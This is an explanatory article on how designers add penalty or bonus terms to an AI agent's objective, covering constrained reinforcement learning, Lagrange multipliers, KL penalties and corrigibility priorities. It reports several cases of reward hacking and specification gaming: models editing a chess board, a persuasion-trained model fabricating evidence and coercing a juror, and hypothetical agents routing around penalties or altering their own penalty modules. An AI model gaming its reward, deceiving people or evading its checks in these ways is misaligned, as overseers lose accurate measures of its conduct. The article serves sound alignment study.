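# Secure guidance functions: adding an alignment term to an agent's objective

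## What a guidance term is and what would make it secure

The designer of an AI agent usually cares about more than whether it does its task. A sales agent should sell without lying, and a cleaning robot should clean without breaking things. One way to ask for both is to score the agent on its task and adjust that score by a second quantity, called a guidance term. The designer can subtract it as a penalty for bad behavior or add it as a bonus for good behavior.

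Designers need such a term because an agent can be skilled at a task and still behave badly. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), which models an agent with both an assigned task and a rule of conduct, cites several recent examples. In one, AI models that could not beat a chess program by ordinary play sometimes edited the board instead.

"Secure guidance function" is not a standard term in AI research. Here it means a guidance term whose measured value keeps tracking the agent's true conduct, however hard a capable optimiser works against the term in search of a high score. "Secure" is meant as it is for a lock, which is judged by how well it resists someone trying to open it.

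### Agents, policies and optimisers

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses. A policy can either fix one action for each situation or give each available action a probability. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introduction to reinforcement learning, covers both kinds. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent repeatedly acts and receives a number called the reward, while a training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the average total reward.

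The task objective, written U, is the quantity the designer builds the agent to maximise before adding any guidance. In reinforcement learning it is normally the total reward, averaged over all the ways events might turn out.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a set of possibilities for the ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches through possible settings of a neural network, and so is a planning program, because it compares plans. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because the search for a shape that would keep water in the bottle was done by its human designer.

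A guidance term can be subject to two searches. The training algorithm looks for a policy with a good score, and the trained network may also compare plans as it acts. Optimisation pressure is how hard either search pushes the policy towards a high score. A weak search tries a few obvious options, while a strong one also reaches options the designer never thought of.

### The combined objective

The basic formula is short:

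J = U − λP

J is the combined score that the optimiser works on. U is the task objective, and P is the penalty, which measures unwanted conduct. The guidance weight λ (lambda) sets how much task reward one unit of penalty is worth. J, U and P all depend on the policy, so a change in the agent's behaviour can change both U and P at once. A designer who prefers to reward good conduct writes J = U + λG instead, where G is the bonus.

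Suppose U gives the cleaning robot one point for each room it cleans in a night, and P counts the objects it breaks. With λ = 5, each broken object cancels the points from five clean rooms. If careless driving lets the robot clean eight extra rooms but breaks one object, it scores 8 − 5 = 3 points more than careful driving. With λ = 10, it scores 2 points less.

The same form appears with very different penalties. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write it as U = u − μR, where u is the AI's active goal (such as curing a cancer or filtering spam), R measures how much the AI changes the world, and μ corresponds to λ.

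The weight is meaningful only relative to the units of the penalty and the task reward. In *Embedded Safety-Aligned Intelligence via Differentiable Internal Alignment Embeddings* (2025), the penalty is typically about 10 and the task reward about 1, so a weight of about 0.1 puts them on the same scale. The paper predicts that a weight near zero would produce a policy that ignores harm, and that a weight above 1 would produce one too cautious to do its task well. These numbers would not apply to a penalty in other units.

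### Proxies and gaming

In practice, U and P are both proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins for what the designer wants. The robot can't count broken objects directly, so P has to count something a machine can detect, such as jolts on a bump sensor. The true value is what the designer really wants, including avoiding harms that no term measures.

A proxy can be good until somebody has a reason to game it. A teacher who sets homework and looks over the answers gets a fair picture of who has understood the lesson. Once the marks count towards a final grade, some students copy from a friend, and the marks stop showing what the students know. This is Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. If the teacher then takes off marks for identical answers, that deduction is a guidance term, but it is also a proxy. A student who copies and then changes the wording escapes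 it.

Gaming means getting a higher score without the achievement it is supposed to reflect, or a lower penalty without the better conduct. AI researchers also call it reward hacking or specification gaming. *AI Alignment*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes specification gaming as meeting the measurable objective while defeating the purpose of the task. An optimiser can do this without ill will, because it ranks options by score and returns the gamed option if that scores highest.

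Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, documented a clear case with language models. They built a persuasion game from records of historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model plays the prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence. A second model plays a juror and reports how likely it is to convict after each of three rounds. The experimenters rewarded the prosecutor for raising that likelihood, with a small additional reward for correct formatting. After training, the prosecutor was much more persuasive, but it also invented far more evidence and used more coercive language on the juror.

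The reward was the rise in the juror's belief, which was a proxy for arguing well from the evidence. Some honest techniques, such as logical argument, also went with larger shifts in belief, so dishonesty was not the only way to score. But the reward treated honest and dishonest shifts alike, so training could settle on whatever was easiest to find. When the experimenters asked the models about their own fabricated claims, the models often accepted them as true, so not all of the fabrication was deliberate.

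### Three requirements

A secure guidance term has to do three things:

1. measure the right thing;
2. outweigh whatever the agent gains by violating it;
3. survive the optimiser's search for loopholes.

Wei and colleagues then added a penalty to their persuasion reward, and its details show how much depends on the choice of measure. They listed eleven kinds of misaligned persuasion, including false information, threats and the impersonation of authority. An auditing model reads each game and marks each kind as present or absent, and the penalty is λ times the number present. Because the penalty counts kinds of misconduct rather than instances, a prosecutor that invents six facts gets the same penalty under "false information" as one that invents a single fact. Wei and colleagues also do not claim that the list covers every form of misaligned persuasion. And the same language model serves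 as both juror and auditor, so a fabrication good enough to pass for real evidence could in principle both raise the reward and avoid the penalty.

Even an accurate penalty fails if misconduct adds more to the task reward than the penalty subtracts. In the persuasion game, the juror's belief runs from 0 to 1 and the experimenters set λ at 0.3, so one further kind of misconduct raises the score whenever it lifts the final belief by more than 0.3. A stubborn juror starts at 0.1. A prosecutor that used two kinds of misconduct and fully convinced this juror would score 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, leaving formatting aside, which beats any honest argument that shifts the juror by less than 0.3. Armstrong and Levinstein address this problem by capping the task objective but not the penalty, so that past a certain level of impact, no achievement can outweigh the penalty. They also want the cap to be fairly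 easy to reach, so that the AI can do nearly as well as possible without extreme measures.

Even a heavy weight has no effect on conduct that the penalty doesn't register. The cleaning robot's bump sensor may match the true count of breakages on every night the designer has checked. The search may then find a way of driving that slowly pushes a lamp off a desk without a jolt. P stays at zero, so λP is zero for any λ. The third item on the list is a separate requirement from the first because a measure that is accurate for all the behaviour anyone has seen can still fail on behaviour that a stronger search will find.

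Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, describes what would happen if designers patched each failure as it came up. In its imagined example, programmers build an AI to make people happy. As the AI grows more capable, it plans to give people heroin, and the programmers add a large penalty for that. It then plans to use cocaine. They penalise every listed drug, and the AI starts researching a new one. They penalise the AI for forcibly giving anyone a psychoactive drug, and it plans to have a separate machine do it, then to pay humans to do it. Each time, the best remaining option is whichever one is most similar to the forbidden option without being covered by the penalty, because whatever made the forbidden option score well makes similar options score well too.

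The argument applies only if the system is searching for what scores well, the designer lacks a complete specification of what is valuable, and the set of options is too rich for anyone to check them all. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square can't be circumvented, because there are only nine squares and no undiscovered one that works like the centre. Arbital holds that nearly all real-world settings are this rich.

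One commenter on the article accepted most of this but doubted that it mattered much. He thought that maximising something while ruling out bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty looked "totally doomed", so anyone was unlikely to build such a system. The article's author suspected that they disagreed over whether advanced agents will search for a maximum across a rich set of options at all. The commenter was too hopeful about what people build, at least for small research systems, because the persuasion penalty is a list of forbidden methods attached to a quantity to maximise. That doesn't show whether anyone would rely on such a list for a far more capable system, and formal results on gaming give little reason to think it would be wise.

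### Where guidance can enter

The formula suggests a single place for guidance, the reward, but designers have others.

The training reward is the most familiar place to add a guidance term. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, trained software agents to defend a simulated computer network. The ordinary reward ignored certain servers that mattered for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, so in one version the researchers added a bonus of λ each time an action helped to protect them. Guidance of this sort shapes the policy only during training. Afterwards, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, the agent's actions depend on what it has learned and no longer on the reward. Their example is an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It may have learned to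 go to doors or to go to red things, and either would earn the same training score.

A designer can instead put a limit on the training problem. Wei and colleagues state their aim as making the persuasion as effective as possible while keeping an alignment score L at or above a required level L₀. Under such a limit, no gain in persuasion can make up for a score below L₀. In their experiment, they trained with the weighted penalty. The two forms are closely related, since the method of Lagrange multipliers turns a limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight.

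Another option is to penalise distance from a reference policy that the designer already trusts. P then measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference. The designer doesn't need to list bad acts, but the term discourages good departures as well as bad ones, and its soundness depends on how far the reference policy deserves that trust.

Guidance can also act on the choice of actions at run time. Mujtaba and colleagues took a defender trained on the ordinary reward alone and blended its policy with a second one that favours actions protecting the neglected servers. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the blend. If the trained policy gives a protective action a probability of 10% and the second policy gives it 70%, then α = 0.5 gives it 40%. Unlike λ, α sets a fixed share of control, so a large task reward cannot outweigh the guidance. But at α = 0.5, any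 bad action the trained policy tends to take keeps at least half its original probability, and the second policy relies on action scores that are themselves proxies.

The last place is the rule by which an agent accepts changes to itself. An agent that can rewrite its own code may alter the part that computes the penalty. In Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme, the AI calculates R from its own probability estimates, so a change to the module that makes those estimates, or even to the way it prepares their inputs, could change what R means while the formula stays the same. A guidance rule would allow a modification only if the modified agent still met the original standard. Armstrong and Levinstein are not fully reassured by the argument that such a rule is unnecessary because an AI committed to low impact would make sure its successors were too.

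## Weighted penalties, hard limits and strict priorities

Suppose an agent can choose between two plans. Plan A earns a task reward of 6 with no penalty, and plan B earns 10 with a penalty of 5. Under the combined score J = U − λP, plan A scores 6 for any weight λ, and plan B scores 10 − 5λ. The two tie at λ = 0.8, so the agent chooses B when λ is lower and A when it is higher.

To pick a weight, the designer has to decide how much task reward a unit of misconduct is worth, which few people can readily do. Deciding how much misconduct to tolerate is often easier. Suppose the designer limits the average penalty to 2. Plan A is well within the limit and plan B exceeds it, but the agent can do better than A by choosing between them at random. If it chooses B with probability q, its average penalty is 5q and its average reward is 6 + 4q. The limit allows q to be as high as 0.4, which gives an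 average reward of 7.6.

If the limit is relaxed from 2 to 3, the agent can use B 60% of the time and earn 8.4, which is 0.8 more than before. This gain per unit of permitted penalty equals the penalty weight at which the two plans tied. It is the Lagrange multiplier of the limit, the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as the limit loosens. If each unit of penalty were weighted at less than 0.8, the agent would do best to use B all the time. At a higher weight, it would do best to avoid B altogether, and at 0.8 every mixture scores the same. A limit that doesn't bind has a multiplier of zero. Raising the limit from 5 to 6, for example, gains nothing because a limit of 5 already lets the agent use B all the time.

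A designer can find this value of λ without working out the best mixture. Let d be the limit. For each trial λ, the designer takes the highest value of U − λ(P − d) that any plan achieves. In the example this is the larger of 6 + 2λ (plan A) and 10 − 3λ (plan B). This maximum starts at 10 when λ = 0 and falls until λ = 0.8, the value the designer needs, where it equals the best reward within the limit, 7.6. It then rises. Its slope is the limit minus the penalty of the best plan, which is −3 where B is best and +2 where A is best. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) proves the same for a language model held close to a reference policy. A training program therefore only has to measure whether the average penalty is above or below the limit to determine which way to move λ.

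### Limits in reinforcement learning

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. A discount factor γ (gamma), usually a little below 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with a limit on its expected total. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) takes this definition from Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject and applies it to text: the state is everything written so far, and the action is the next word or word fragment. The problem is then

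maximise U(π) subject to P_k(π) ≤ d_k for every k

where π is the policy, P_k is the expected total of the k-th cost and d_k is its limit.

The usual training method alternates between two steps, which Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, set out in general form. The first step improves the policy on the task reward minus each cost times its current multiplier. The second adjusts each multiplier:

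λ_k ← max(0, λ_k + η(P_k − d_k))

where η (eta) is a step size. The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds its limit and falls otherwise, but never below zero, since a negative multiplier would reward misconduct. The attraction is that nobody has to guess the weight. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot-control models, adopts the method because a fixed penalty makes the result sensitive to a hand-picked weight and can leave high-reward runs favoured even when they exceed the cost limit.

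The multiplier often oscillates instead of converging. In the two-plan example, suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.1, and the agent switches to whichever plan is best in each round. Plan B exceeds the limit by 3, so λ rises to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Plan A is then best, and its slack of 2 lowers λ to 0.7, which makes B best again. The process settles into a cycle of five rounds, two of which use B. The agent therefore uses B 40% of the time on average, which is the right answer. But it doesn't follow the 40% mixture in any single round, so a designer who stops training and deploys the current policy gets either A or B.

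Changing the policy gradually doesn't fix this. If q changes in proportion to 4 − 5λ and λ changes in proportion to 5q − 2, the pair circles the solution (q = 0.4, λ = 0.8) instead of settling on it. λ grows for as long as the penalty exceeds the limit, so by the time the penalty has fallen back to the limit, λ is high enough to keep pushing it lower. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this with an "optimistic" update, which anticipates the next change from the most recent ones. The aim is for the final policy to converge, not just the average over training.

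### What a limit on an average lets through

Suppose a designer limits the average penalty to 2 per run. A plan that incurs a penalty of 200 in one run out of a hundred, and none in the others, meets this limit exactly. If 2 stands for a scratched table and 200 for a death, a limit meant to allow scratched tables also allows one death per hundred runs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey covering safe learning in robots, notes that methods that limit the average penalty do not guarantee that any particular run is safe, and that approximation or sampling errors can breach even the average limit.

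A partial remedy is to make each cost either 0 or 1, as Girgis and colleagues do. The average is then the share of runs with a violation, so a limit of 0.01 allows violations in at most one run in a hundred. This makes the limit much easier to understand, but it counts a scrape the same as a fatal collision. A designer who wants to distinguish them needs a separate, tighter limit for fatal collisions.

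*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a policy may also break its limits during training, while the multiplier is still adapting, and that the method is no substitute for a filter that blocks unsafe actions outright. Such violations hardly matter in a simulator, but they do matter for a physical robot or a model that collects feedback from real users. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy run during training to meet the limits, including the altered versions that the method tries only to gather feedback. It proves that this holds with high probability, but the limits still apply to a policy's average across runs, so a single run can exceed them.

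### Solutions that no weight finds

A third plan, C, has a reward of 7 and a penalty of 2. It meets the limit and earns more than A, so a designer who must commit to a single plan should choose it. But no weight λ gives C the highest score, because its score of 7 − 2λ beats A's only if λ is below 0.5 and beats B's only if λ is above 1.

The three plans all lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of options on which neither reward nor conduct can improve without the other getting worse. On a graph of reward against penalty, C lies below the straight line from A to B, which makes the frontier non-convex. Maximising a weighted sum is like sliding a straight ruler across the graph and choosing the last point it touches. The weights set the ruler's angle, but no angle makes C the last point, so no choice of weights selects C.

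Adjusting the weight during training doesn't help either, because the agent still maximises a weighted sum at every moment. Even with C available, λ still hovers around 0.8 and the agent still alternates between A and B. Randomly mixing A and B earns a higher average reward than C, 7.6 against 7, for the same average penalty. But it uses B two times in five, and a designer may well refuse to deploy that. Finding C requires discarding every plan over the limit and then choosing the best of the rest.

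In theory, the trade-off curve of a constrained Markov decision process has no dents if the agent may use any random mixture of policies. Real training searches a narrower space, such as the parameters of one neural network or a collection of written prompts, so the curve may have dents.

### Language models trained under limits

Researchers applied these methods to language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model trains to score well on that prediction. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) split the judgement in two. Crowdworkers ranked answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also marked whether each answer was safe across 14 categories of harm. If the question is how to become a serial killer, a detailed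 answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The workers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall ranking.

Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a separate cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model gives positive numbers to harmful answers and negative numbers to harmless ones. They wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but reinforcement learning offered no straightforward way to ensure that. They instead limited the average cost, with an adjustable margin, and trained with a Lagrange multiplier.

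After three rounds on a model with 7 billion parameters, the share of answers that human raters judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and the raters also found the model more helpful. The multiplier can't explain all of this improvement, because each round brought new preference data and the later rounds added prompts from people deliberately trying to provoke harmful answers. A comparison with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, better isolates the multiplier's effect. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even the intermediate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge. However, seven weights cover that range only coarsely. Where the frontier never curves inward, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should do about as well, so the experiment mostly shows how hard that value is to guess.

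Later work filled some gaps in the theory. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and proposes a version that does. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the problem to interactions of any length and proves that its algorithms, which don't fit a reward model, converge.

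By 2026 many developers were training with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which doesn't easily accommodate limits. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers and grades each one by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation. If all the answers in a group earn the same task reward and differ only in their penalties, each score is a constant minus λP, where P is the penalty and λ is its weight. The division cancels λ, so weights of 0.1 and 10 produce the same update. When rewards differ too, the cancellation is only partial, but Girgis and colleagues show that changing one multiplier still alters the effective weight of everything else. They solve this by grading the reward and each penalty separately, then combining the grades using the multipliers.

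They tested it on a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters that plans a car's path through recorded traffic scenes. The limits required the model to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the correct direction in 99% of scenes. Before reinforcement learning, it stayed on the drivable area in 78.9% of test scenes. Training with equal fixed weights lowered this to 66.1%, because the model learned to make faster progress. The constrained version reached 92.8%, or 88.7% if the rewards and costs were mixed before grading, both below the required 99%. In a second experiment, on school mathematics problems, they made brevity the objective and correctness a constraint, so that a model could not gain by giving shorter but wrong answers.

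*Safety as a Budget* (2026) reports the same cancellation and a further problem with the scorer that measures harm. If the scorer scores every penalty 1 unit too low, a loop with a limit of 2 lets the true average rise to 3. The paper corrects the scorer using a few hundred labelled training responses and keeps the multiplier out of the normalisation. With both changes, 4.8% of responses on unseen tests were harmful, compared with 8.9% under standard GRPO. The correction covers errors on the kind of response in the labelled sample, so it is unclear whether it would work for plans that hide their penalties.

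*CAPO* (Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison for agents that use tools. Its agents handle customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, with limits on requests to hand the customer to a human, on excess tool calls and on the length of the system prompt. These limits are operational, not moral, but the optimisation problem is the same. As a baseline, the researchers trained agents with GRPO under two sets of fixed penalties, one lighter and one heavier. In their own method, a second model rewrites the agent's instructions and the agent's network stays unchanged. Each limit has a multiplier that rises while the agent breaks it. The table gives the share of tasks completed and whether the agent met every limit.

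| Agent and domain | Lighter fixed penalties | Heavier fixed penalties | Adaptive multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, airline | 30%, met | 15%, broken | 30%, met |
| 8B, retail | 25%, broken | 2.5%, met | 30%, met |
| 8B, telecoms | 0%, broken | 0%, broken | 15%, met |
| 32B, airline | 15%, met | 0%, met | 25%, met |
| 32B, retail | 30%, met | 12.5%, met | 37.5%, met |
| 32B, telecoms | 17.5%, met | 2.5%, met | 30%, met |

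8B and 32B are the model sizes, in billions of parameters. No fixed setting suited every case. The heavier penalties brought the smaller retail agent within its limits by making it nearly useless, and on the airline tasks they raised its requests for a human from 20% to 60%. The last column has different weights and also changes prompts instead of networks, so it can't be used to isolate the effect of the multipliers. The airline figures move in steps of 5 points, which suggests only about 20 test tasks.

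Comparisons among prompt-writing methods support the same conclusion. Across three domains and two OpenAI models, Dong and colleagues' method met every limit in all six cases, while each rival that used a fixed score or Pareto ranking did so in at most one. Some passes were narrow. One airline prompt scored 104.9 for excess tool calls against a limit of 105. When the researchers added noise to the measurements used to set the multipliers, agents in two of the three domains broke at least one limit.

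A multiplier can also reach its maximum, at which point it becomes a fixed weight again and a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. When Dong and colleagues set the tool-call limit so tight that no prompt they found could meet it, its multiplier rose to its maximum and stayed there. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a test of clinical agents, capped the safety multiplier at 6 to keep training stable. The constrained agent was safer than one trained with plain GRPO, but it still missed 82.1% of the cases in which it should have referred the patient to a specialist or hospital.

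### Strict priority

Designers who don't want task reward to make up for worse conduct can use a lexicographic ordering, which compares options on the most important quantity first and uses the next one only to break ties. If conduct comes first, a plan with no penalty beats a plan with a penalty of 0.001, even if the second plan earns a million in task reward. The usual objection to strict priority is that a trivial difference in conduct overrides any amount of task reward. If the conduct measurements are noisy, exact ties almost never occur, so task reward hardly affects the choice.

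Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the most developed version for AI. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi studies a game in which an assistant can act at once and disable its off switch, wait for a human to approve the action or turn it off, or shut itself down. Five separate scores rank its behaviour:

1. deference, which is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting at once or shutting down unprompted;
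2. switch access, a penalty for changing whether the off switch is expected to work;
3. truthfulness, which is +1 if everything the assistant says is true and −1 otherwise;
4. caution, a penalty for changing what the assistant could still achieve on a set of other goals;
5. usefulness at the task, which never exceeds a bound B in either direction.

Nayebi's combination is a weighted sum with large enough gaps between the weights, though Nayebi calls it lexicographic. With B = 1, and 0.5 as the smallest caution penalty that has to count, weights of 11, 8, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy the conditions. Waiting instead of acting then gains 2 × 11 = 22 points. Truthfulness, caution and the task can together shift the total by at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19, so they can't outweigh deference. A weight can dominate only because B limits the rewards competing with it, just as Armstrong and Levinstein's cap limits the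 task objective.

Under these conditions, Nayebi proves that every optimal assistant waits whenever it can, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth, avoids irreversible steps, and only then does its task as well as possible. He also proves that a corrigible agent can still do net harm. To rule that out, he must also assume that the human turns the assistant off whenever its action looks worse than stopping, and that shutting down at the start is not harmful on average.

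The most obvious drawback is that the assistant asks permission for everything. A human has to review each action and judge it correctly, so the guarantee shifts much of the work of ensuring safety from the agent to its supervisor. This is hardly practical for an agent that takes thousands of steps an hour.

When the five scores are learned from data, the probability of failure in the one-round game is at most a constant times the error. With the weights above, the constant is about 2.5, so a combined error of 0.01 allows failure up to 2.5% of the time. The abstract describes the error as mean-squared, but the theorem requires a bound on the largest error over every possible history, which is a stricter condition. The difference matters because an optimiser searches for the histories where a learned score is most wrong, and the error on those can be large even when the average error is small.

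The result for several rounds requires a very short-sighted agent. Nayebi's condition is that each safety margin must exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and S is the sum of the five weights, with the last multiplied by B. The margin for caution is always smaller than the fourth weight, while S is more than four times that weight because the first three weights are each larger than the fourth. The condition can therefore hold only if γ/(1 − γ) is below 1/8, which means γ must be below 1/9. A reward one round away would then count for less than a ninth as much as a reward now, whereas designers commonly use discount factors of 0.9 or more. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, but this also raises S, so the limit on γ remains. The bound on failure also grows exponentially with the number of rounds. At γ = 0.1, ten rounds multiply it by about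 a billion. The one-round theorem clearly shows what priorities can achieve, but the extension to agents that act over several rounds is too weak to rely on.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

So far the aim has been to change which plan is best. Designers also add bonuses to help an agent learn a task whose reward comes rarely. A robot that gets one point for reaching its charging dock may wander for a long time before it gets any feedback, so the designer gives it a small reward for getting closer.

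Careless bonuses distort behaviour, since a robot rewarded each time it approaches a target can collect more reward by going back and forth. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of bonus that avoids this. Every state s has a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the agent receives a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move from s to s′. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, restate the theorem that any policy that is optimal with the bonus is also optimal without it.

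The reason is that the bonuses cancel. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, they add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + …

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. If the run ends, a final term also remains unless the designer gives end states a potential of zero. Since −Φ(s₀) depends only on where the agent starts, it shifts every policy's total by the same amount.

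The same cancellation makes these bonuses useless for getting an agent to trade reward for alignment. If plans A and B begin in the same state, the bonus changes both scores equally and B stays 4 points ahead, whatever potentials the designer assigns to well-behaved states. The bonus may change what an agent learns before it finds its best policy, but an optimal agent will not give up any reward. A guidance term that makes A score higher cannot have the potential-based form, so the theorem's guarantee against distortion does not apply to it.

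Even as a learning aid, the method has limits. Gupta and colleagues report that for Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action, the bonus is equivalent to starting from different estimates. For methods that adjust the policy directly, they prove that the bonus leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier.

A bonus that looks similar can be disastrous. The value of a state is the reward an agent can expect from there onwards, which may be high even when the immediate reward is low. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines what happens when a reward function conflates immediate reward with value. Its example has three states in a loop: an ordinary state with reward 0, a stepping stone with reward −1 and a goal with a large reward. The agent can stay on the stepping stone or move on to the goal.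 After the goal it returns to the ordinary state, where it waits a long time for another chance at the goal.

Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. An agent that keeps moving earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 a step, which is the best possible. Now suppose the designer knows that the stepping stone is useful and mistakenly gives it a reward of +1. Staying there scores 1 a step, while going round the loop scores 21/102, or about 0.21. The agent therefore stays on the stepping stone forever, and its true reward is −1 a step, the worst possible. A potential-based bonus would not cause this, because an agent that stays put gains nothing from it.

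Marklund and colleagues show that learning rewards from human choices can produce this mistake even when no designer is careless. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. Standard reward learning assumes that people judge a short clip of behaviour by the reward within it, whereas people also consider where the clip leads. If they do this as the paper models it and compare single steps, then with unlimited data the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example, this always yields the worst policy once the goal's reward is large enough. The example is deliberately simple, and the researchers leave the question of how widely the problem occurs to future work. But the risk applies directly to guidance bonuses, many of which reward means such as running a check or consulting a supervisor. An agent can collect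 such a bonus indefinitely without achieving the goal that the check or consultation was meant to serve.

Gupta and colleagues propose learning how much weight to give a designer's auxiliary reward. An inner process trains the agent on a blend of the primary and auxiliary rewards, and an outer process adjusts the blend so that the resulting agent does well on the primary reward alone. If the auxiliary reward turns out to mislead the agent, the outer process can reduce its weight to zero.

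This protects the task from a bad hint, but it would weaken a penalty meant to restrain the task. Plan B earns a task reward of 10 and plan A earns 6, so an outer process that judges by task reward alone would push λ below 0.8 and remove the guidance. Learned weighting can help with alignment only if the outer process already counts good conduct when it judges the agent. A Lagrange multiplier is instead adjusted according to whether the agent's conduct stays within the limit.

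## Penalties for straying from a trusted policy

The penalties described so far need some measure of bad conduct. A designer who lacks one can instead penalise distance from a reference policy, such as a language model that imitates human-written answers. Whether this works depends on how the designer measures the distance, and the most common measure has a serious weakness.

### The KL penalty and the policy it favours

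The common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference policy gives answer y, and π(y) the probability that the new policy does. Then

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where the sum runs over all possible answers. In words, take the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, then average over the answers the new policy gives. The result is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A policy that always gives an answer the reference gave one time in a hundred is log 100, or about 4.6 nats, away.

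The agent maximises

J(π) = average of r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀)

where r is the reward and β is the guidance weight, which earlier sections called λ. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to work on optimal control in the 2000s, which researchers adapted to language models from 2019.

The best policy has a simple form:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms and rearrange to get r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into J makes the reference probabilities cancel, leaving

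J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*.

Suppose the reference policy gives three answers with probabilities 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001, and a reward model scores them 0, 1 and 10. The first two scores are right, but the third answer is worthless and its score of 10 is an error. At β = 2, the three numerators are 0.90, 0.163 and 0.148. They add up to 1.21, so the worthless answer gets a probability of 0.148/1.21, or about 0.12.

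| β | Faulty answer | Useful answer | Average proxy reward | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.118 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.135 | 1.36 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.012 | 9.51 | 6.4 |

As β falls, the probability of the useful answer rises to a maximum of about 13.6% near β = 2.2, then drops almost to zero. The proxy reward rises throughout, so a designer who watches only that number sees steady progress.

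The faulty answer can dominate because its score is so large. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a paper on image generators, shows that when the reward is always 0 or 1, no output can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference. At β = 1, that is a factor of 2.7. In the example, the error of 10 raises the limit to e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

In language models, developers usually estimate the penalty one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes, the reward normally arrives at the end of the answer, while each token incurs a penalty of β times the change in its log-probability. This lets a model cheat with little penalty. In the training that *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses, a model earns reward when its final answer agrees with the majority of its own attempts. It can collect that reward by settling on one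 stock answer without changing the reasoning before it. The penalty then accumulates over only the few answer tokens, whereas changing the reasoning would add to it throughout the text.

### How far a reward model can be trusted

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a policy moves away from its reference. Because human judgements were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the true value. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies while tracking both the proxy and gold scores.

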